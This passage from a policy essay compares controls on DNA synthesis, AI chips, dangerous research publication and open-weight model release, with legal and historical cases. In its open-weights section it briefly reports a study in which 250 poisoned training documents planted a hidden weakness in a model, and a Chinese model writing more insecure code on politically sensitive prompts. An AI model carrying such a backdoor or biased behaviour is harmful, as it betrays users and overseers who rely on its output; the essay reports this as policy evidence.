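Export controls can obstruct repairs of this kind, which need experts from several countries. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that the *Science* paper had authors at American, Swiss and British institutions. Under American law, giving certain unpublished biological information to a foreign colleague counts as an export to that person's country, even if both are in the same American office. A licence can take a month or more, while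 AI companies often want to finish safety tests within weeks. Some transfers to allied countries need no licence, but the rules on military agents are stricter. Bloomfield and colleagues propose exempting approved testing organisations, which would keep the control on dangerous information without delaying the people who check for it.

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company, so a regulator has to control the sale of the machines or what they will make.

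### What the law requires at the end of 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on screening, 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set in an executive order. Organisations that receive federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers, and the requirement comes into full force in October 2027. Approved suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using a screening service the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

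The new US policy on DNA screening is stronger than the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to certify themselves. NIST will test suppliers, and a federal grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. New benchtop DNA synthesisers will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. These details come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary by staff at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

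The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money, so they can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. It encourages screening of all orders but has no means of enforcing it. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier by building on two pending bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published in GEN in June, also called for compulsory screening.

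*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, gives several American experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but doubted that checks by separate suppliers would catch a buyer who divides purchases among them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that machines already in laboratories can still be misused, since the policy encourages but does not oblige manufacturers to buy them back or replace them. She also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but warned that NIST has a great deal to do quickly and may not get the money.

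The UK government published screening guidance in October 2024. It recommends that suppliers check orders and customers but does not legally require it, and it is unclear whether anything binding had replaced it by the end of 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the UK, the European Union and New Zealand among the places with initiatives parallel to the American one. It suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling in the American market.

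The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the main regulation still had to be translated before Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, could begin formal scrutiny. The position that governments agreed in June covered only a companion directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*. Both institutions must approve the regulation, so it is very unlikely that screening had become compulsory across the EU by the end of 2026.

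### Chips for advanced AI

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Judged by the number of suppliers, this is the most favourable of the three cases for a regulator.

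Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system, which also covers many chips made abroad if their manufacture depends on American technology. BIS defines the controlled chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

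The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to detect. A chip is far smaller than a reactor, and a shipment to a data centre in a third country may be legal when it leaves the United States.

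Trade restrictions may come slowly even when investigators already suspect a buyer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, until November 2026, when it also added six other Southeast Asian companies.

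Other Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips because they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. The rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips but appeared to let them use the chips remotely.

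#### Changes of policy in 2025 and 2026

American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that would also have controlled some model weights. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In August it authorised sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to China, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers there.

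Using licensing records that a congressional committee released in November 2026, Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. That is about six times the middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. If all the chips had arrived, the approvals would probably have weakened the control more than several years of smuggling.

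A BIS rule restricting remote use of chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change. A company now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies with a parent based in one of those countries also count. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, and the operator may need a licence later if its customers change. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with American headquarters, and formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

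Each H100 chip has a TPP of 16,000, so the limit corresponds to about 750 chips, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach California's. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model in one place, but a much smaller obstacle to using one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, so if these are comparable to H100s, a customer below the limit could run eleven copies.

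Exporters are supposed to find out who the data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of the centre's checks, including whether its customers have Chinese owners, and to treat missing information as a warning sign. The system thus depends on how well a foreign company knows its customers, just as DNA screening depends on how well a supplier knows its own.

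A court may also have to decide whether BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered such arrangements. Congress could settle the question in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that one of several proposals under consideration would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

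#### Whether the controls slow rivals

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which advocates strict controls, argues that export controls are meant to slow China and raise its costs, so some Chinese progress does not prove that they have failed. Chinese company founders have named the shortage of computing power as their main constraint. Domestic chips have slower memory and weaker connections, and smuggled ones arrive in small, irregular batches, which makes large training runs difficult. The brief also notes that DeepSeek trained its flagship models on chips bought before the controls or rented abroad, and that China's drive for its own chip industry dates from 2014. It goes too far in treating the black market as proof that controls work. Smuggling shows that legal supply falls short of demand, but not how much computing power China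 still lacks.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but doubts that chips will be a lasting control point. Developers can also improve models through more efficient methods, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for these. DeepSeek used such methods to release a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The article recommends combining controls, including limits on training compute, restrictions on which queries models will answer, and checks on who uses models through the cloud.

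Simple arithmetic can convert a rival's shortage of compute into a delay. If each year the leading developers quadruple their training compute and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability, their effective compute grows eightfold a year. A rival with the same methods and growth rate but only 1/*k* of the compute reaches any given level log *k* ÷ log 8 years later. The delay is 4 months with half the compute, 8 months with a quarter and 13 months with a tenth.

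If compute were the only cause, the lags of 4 to 8 months that testers measured would therefore correspond to between half and a quarter of the leaders' compute. Distillation probably shortens the lag, so the true shortage may be greater. On these assumptions, a constant compute disadvantage produces a constant delay, and a regulator that wants a longer preparation window has to keep widening the gap.

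A rival can offset part of its compute shortage by using more efficient methods. If a rival with a quarter of the leaders' compute finds a method that needs only half as much, its lag falls from 8 months to 4. But if it publishes the method, the leaders can adopt it too, and once they do the lag returns to 8 months. Efficiency undermines the controls only to the extent that the rival's methods stay more efficient than the leaders'.

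For training, this makes FDD's claim about delay more convincing than Chatham House's doubts, but the delay is probably a matter of months. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyberattacks also shortened between 2025 and 2026, while the controls were in force, though unevenly enforced. Chip controls do little to stop a foreign group that already has modest hardware from running a model once its weights are public.

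### The three cases side by side

Fissile material comes closest to meeting all four conditions, though Kemp's argument about substitutes is a serious objection even there. Screening DNA orders is the easiest of the three controls to extend, because most of the missing coverage is due to gaps in the law. Chips have the fewest suppliers, but individual governments are inconsistent about whom to sell to.

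| | Fissile material | DNA synthesis | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes for complete plants, less so for parts | No: many companies, and machines in customers' own laboratories | Yes: a few designers and one dominant manufacturer |
| No easy substitute | None for the material, but states can build their own centrifuges | Partly: biologists can alter existing DNA | Partly: weaker domestic chips, more efficient methods and distillation |
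| Visible purchases | Good for reactors and large plants, poor for dual-use parts | Good where the supplier screens, otherwise poor | Moderate for large data centres, poor after resale or rental |
| Telling legitimate buyers from others | Inspections and limits on enrichment help, but civil and military work overlap | Fairly good, because institutions can vouch for researchers | Difficult: the same chips serve every purpose, and ownership can be hidden |
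| Main way round | Intermediaries and manufacture in countries with weak controls | Suppliers that do not screen, and older benchtop machines | Smuggling and remote use |
| Delay gained | Perhaps ten years against states that rely on imports, much less against those that do not | Unknown, because nobody can count the attackers it deterred | Probably months for training, and little for running published models |

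## Restricting research and publication

A supplier can refuse to sell a centrifuge or a chip, but a scientist who makes a dangerous discovery already has it and can publish it for almost nothing. The regulator may hear of the work only once the results exist. It can then try to keep the details out of print, require a licence to publish them, or try to stop similar work before it starts. Governments tried all three after two teams altered a bird flu virus in 2011.

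### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is an avian influenza virus that rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. By 2011 it had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, although Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, notes that this figure leaves out anyone who never saw a doctor. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how influenza spreads among humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

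American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review both papers. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals omit the details needed to repeat the experiments, and that only researchers who needed those details receive them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented. The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and the researchers agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked.

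In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then gave the NSABB revised manuscripts with more information about how the altered viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

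The members had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that they had also found no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency willing to run one. A regulator that wants to withhold part of a paper must therefore already have a system for sharing that part when the paper arrives, because nobody could build one in three months.

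Withholding the details would also have done nothing to prevent accidents at the two original laboratories, which already had the virus. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the NSABB worried mainly about deliberate misuse and only secondarily about an escape from a laboratory trying to repeat the work.

The Dutch government used export controls instead. It could not simply ban the paper, but European Union rules require a licence to export certain dual-use technology, and officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export. Fouchier at first refused to apply. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty at six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He later applied and received the licence in April 2012, as reported in CIDRAP's *Dutch officials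 approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court. EU rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier said his work was basic, although he had elsewhere presented it as a step toward vaccines. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to dispute. The courts therefore never settled whether the government could demand a licence for such a paper.

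Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, thought researchers would still have to apply for an export licence. He also noted that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though it would spread worldwide online within minutes. The rule depended on where the publisher was, which has no bearing on how dangerous the information is.

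### Stopping the work before it starts

Because of the H5N1 dispute, American officials began to intervene earlier, when scientists apply for money. In 2013 the US health department set conditions for funding experiments that would make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. The most important condition was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a pathogen that is very unlikely to evolve naturally protects nobody, and the research becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

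In 2014, American government laboratories reported a series of accidents, including a shipment of live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead and the discovery of forgotten smallpox samples. None involved altered pandemic viruses, but that October the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The health department's pause ended in December 2017, when the department adopted a review process for its own grants.

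Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of another and rejected the fourth. Epstein finds that number hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety staff, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work escaped review.

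The current U.S. rules date from July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all earlier policies and banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets that definition if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it evade vaccines, and could also seriously harm society. An independent body reviews proposals that might meet the definition. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

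Earlier policies on dual-use research listed 15 pathogens and toxins. Judging experiments by their likely outcome also covers organisms that nobody thought to list, but it requires scientists to predict the results of work they have not done. Some researchers objected to this requirement in earlier versions, arguing that an experiment with a predictable result would be pointless. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rest on a prediction.

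Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, told Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the new US policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and asked for investment in safer laboratories instead. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as risky on hold until the agency issues its own instructions, which were due by mid-November.

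The policy has two large gaps. It covers only institutions and scientists that take federal money, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that stopping those that don't would take new legislation. It also does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign organisation or person on a list of concern is involved.

Publication remains largely up to the journals. The policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for risky manuscripts, but in a survey that Holtcamp described in 2012, only 7.7 per cent of the 155 life science journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use papers. Journals also sometimes refuse government requests to withhold a paper. In 2005 the health department asked *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how an attacker might poison the milk supply, but the journal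 published it, arguing that open inquiry makes the public safer.

Review at the grant stage affects few projects. One team screened 3,444 annual progress reports to NIH and flagged 2.9 per cent as possibly dual-use. A second team flagged 1.6 per cent of 734 research registrations as possibly more serious cases, but on closer inspection found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public.

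### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, the viruses that kill bacteria, and many antibiotics depend on fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules, so they might not work against it.

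Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making one, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that several people who now agree had earlier been trying to do so. According to Common Dreams, the scientists wanted a ban to cover even mirror bacteria engineered to be safe, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger.

The timing made agreement on mirror life much easier than on H5N1. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their papers and claimed that their work would help against a natural pandemic. Mirror-life researchers gave up a goal that *Biological risk from the mirror world* put decades away, and the Carnegie Endowment says that, by most accounts, mirror bacteria offer no substantial benefits. Mirror bacteria also fail the "No Blue Sky" test outright.

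Some scientists think the warning about mirror cells overstated the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one critic, Dr Perrin, wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might still work. That uncertainty is a reason for more research on the danger, but scientists can do much of it without making a living mirror cell.

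The commitments on mirror life so far are mostly voluntary. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists a statement from a 2025 conference at Asilomar, California, that nobody should create mirror life until research convincingly rules out severe risks. It also lists a recommendation from UNESCO's bioethics committee for a precautionary global moratorium. The UK's public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. The American policy of July 2026 goes furthest, since it counts creating mirror organisms among the outcomes that can make research ineligible for federal money, but it does not cover privately funded work.

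Nobody has yet tested these commitments against a laboratory close to making mirror life. According to Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that scientists had already built several of its basic parts, including enzymes. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, because they seem to last longer in the body. A regulator would therefore have to allow work on the molecules while deciding how far toward a whole cell researchers may go.

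### Encryption code and printable guns

Governments have also tried to stop people publishing code. For much of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys, were easy to export. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one using idle time on about 120 workstations.

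American export rules applied to encryption software but not to books. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, reached users abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's human-readable source code. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the software without breaking American law.

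Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department refused to let him share an encryption program called Snuffle or the paper describing it. A district court ruled that the paper and the source code were speech, according to Lawfare, a law and security publication. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with Bernstein, but the appeal court withdrew their decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

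The government announced new rules in September 1999 and put them into effect in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could now export consumer encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. Anyone publishing source code only had to tell the government where to find it. Bernstein's victory on appeal therefore never became a binding precedent.

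By 1999, US export controls on encryption were doing little to limit its spread. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries that year, so the rules mainly cost American companies sales. The rules also left a lasting weakness, because many websites went on supporting the weak encryption allowed for export. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers to use it.

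Printable guns followed a similar course much faster. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic single-shot pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then ordered Wilson to take them down while it decided whether he needed an export licence. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

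Defense Distributed asked for a ruling and waited almost two years, then sued in 2015. In 2016 an appeal court voted two to one against letting it post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if the company won, it would have lost only time, but that if it posted the files and lost, they would stay online forever. Economists make a similar argument for waiting when one choice is irreversible. The argument had less force here because the Liberator files were already public. The dissenting judge considered the restriction an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

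In 2018 the government agreed in a settlement to let the company publish the files. The company put them online in late July, but a few days later a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. Wilson began selling the files to American customers by post instead. The government then moved most of the files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to put working gun files online. The change took full effect in 2021, eight years after the first 100,000 downloads.

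### Prior restraint

In the United States, the First Amendment limits a regulator's power to restrict publication. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

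The government came closest to meeting that standard in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the information secret wherever it came from. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

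Warren's order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November. No appeal court ruled on whether Warren was right.

Stewart's test requires near certainty of harm, so an American court could strike down a publication delay even when a comparison of expected values clearly supports it. Conditions on grants mostly avoid this problem because the government is choosing what to pay for. This helps explain why American policy on pathogens covers only federally funded research.

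### Whether model weights are speech

One argument for protecting model weights under the First Amendment, made in Lawfare, is that language models are models of expressive activity and so count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, a restriction on publishing weights would have to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, under which the government must show a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means.

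The fact that people can't read model weights probably doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects them. A film stored as a digital file is also unreadable without a machine, and the First Amendment protects films. The argument against protection starts from the Bernstein case, in which the district court protected source code partly because it is a language that people read and write. Nobody reads billions of weights, and developers publish them so that computers can run them.

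An intermediate position is that code can be speech and the government can still regulate what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A rule on model weights would have a good claim to the same treatment if it applied only to models able to carry out serious cyberattacks, but not if it applied to models that express certain opinions.

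Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* examined SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the free-speech objections, including the one about model weights, were weak. The question was still open enough that *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examined it again.

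Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor has to decide quickly, a court has to review any refusal promptly, and the government has to prove its case. The appeal judges who sided with Bernstein had faulted the encryption rules partly for lacking these safeguards. A licensing office that took two years to answer, as the State Department did with Defense Distributed, would be easy to challenge.

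### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous result may become public even if each researcher who finds it has good judgment, because only one of them has to publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten groups independently discover the same dangerous result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent.

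In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission out of the journals, in case Germany used it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined and published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard's side then gave up and published too.

The 40 per cent figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same flawed study, they tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of publication falls toward 5 per cent. Real groups share much of their evidence, so the true figure is probably between the two. The chance also rises with the number of groups, just as a dangerous buyer's chance of success rises with the number of suppliers.

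One remedy is for each group to demand more evidence before it publishes. To bring the combined chance back to 5 per cent, each of the ten would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.5 per cent. Suppose each group estimates the net benefit of publishing, with errors that follow a bell curve, and publishes whenever the estimate is above zero. It would have to raise that threshold to about 0.9 standard deviations. This would rarely suppress a useful result. If a result were as beneficial as the dangerous one was harmful, each group would still publish it about 76 per cent of the time, so at least one of the ten almost certainly would.

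If several groups could publish the same research and only one wants to, that group has probably underestimated the danger, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that such a group should give weight to the others' judgment and, in some cases, follow the majority. If ten groups voted, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, at least six would be wrong about three times in a million, assuming their errors were independent.

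A vote requires the groups to know about each other and to share the dangerous result with every voter. No group should have a veto. If each group could block publication and wrongly objected to 5 per cent of safe papers, together they would block 40 per cent of safe papers.

### Limited sharing, and what a warning reveals

The sharing system that the NSABB lacked in 2012 now exists on a small scale. In 2025, *Science* published the Microsoft-led study of DNA screening described in the previous section and let its team withhold the riskiest data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material and shares it with applicants after checking who they are and why they want it. This works for a study read mainly by a few hundred specialists, but it would be much harder for a result that thousands of hospitals needed.

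Researchers may also need help judging whether their own work is dangerous. Holtcamp describes a study that accidentally produced an unusually lethal mousepox virus and raised fears that someone could do the same to smallpox. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to the classified information on who might have smallpox. The Dutch academy of sciences proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage. The government declined in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that those offices were not independent.

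Any official judgment about danger also reveals information. When the American government went to court in 1979 to block Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, it revealed that the article was substantially right. A halt in publication can be informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

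An official list of dangerous experiments carries the same risk and gathers the information in one place. A state weapons programme would learn little from it, but it could save a less expert group months of searching. The regulator can publish broad categories, such as the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, and keep specific examples for reviewers with security clearance. Honest scientists then cannot always tell what the rule forbids, and some will avoid safe work to be sure of complying.

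The risk of publishing a warning depends on how new the danger is and how soon anyone could act on it. An attacker learns nothing from a warning that names smallpox. The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, which came with a long technical report, did draw attention to a danger that few people outside the field had considered. That risk was reasonable because the people closest to making such an organism were a small number of scientists open to persuasion, and an attacker would have had to wait for decades of further research. If a single well-equipped laboratory could already have done the work, the case for warning privately first would have been much stronger.

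## Setting conditions for releasing AI model weights

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer holds the only legitimate copies, and a regulator can attach conditions to publication. From least to most strict, the regulator can impose no condition, require published tests, require safeguards that survive tampering, delay release, require release in tiers, or refuse release above a threshold. After a release, the regulator can still act against the websites that distribute the model and the cloud companies that run it. Stricter conditions sacrifice more of the benefits of open weights, so the regulator needs a rough estimate of those benefits.

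### What people gain from open weights

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can adapt it using patient records that it may not share with an outside company.

Researchers can examine and alter a model they have downloaded, but with a hosted model they normally see only its answers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement by the American AI developer Thinking Machines, says researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly.

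Open weights also increase competition. The Manhattan Institute explains that companies selling access to a published model compete until its price approaches the cost of computing. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That share is good evidence of demand but weak evidence of the wider economic benefit. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of that benefit and relied on estimates for other kinds of openness, such as one that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national GDP in the long run.

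Governments value open weights because they reduce dependence on a few foreign suppliers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclosed their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both.

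Owning a copy of a model protects a user from losing access but does not make the model trustworthy. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans who uncritically adopt Chinese models replace one dependency with another. The Manhattan Institute reports that mentioning Tibet or the Uyghurs made the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. It also cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a hidden weakness in a model, though nobody has publicly shown that a state has done this to a Chinese model.

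### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raising the possibility of sanctions over distillation, and other reports suggested that officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A later copy of the letter has more than 250 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

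The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them gives a few companies control of critical technology. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on harms that have occurred.

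Advocates of releasing model weights mainly cite the precedent of open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. When someone finds a flaw, the software's users have a good reason to install the repair, but a person misusing a model has every reason to keep the old version. The precedent is therefore better evidence that openness is beneficial than that it is safe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and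 mandatory safety tests before release for sufficiently capable models only, whether open or closed.

Amodei rejected the assumption that wide access to a capability helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. The signatories' case is stronger in cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a software flaw first can often repair it within days. Neither side has shown that its example holds for other fields.

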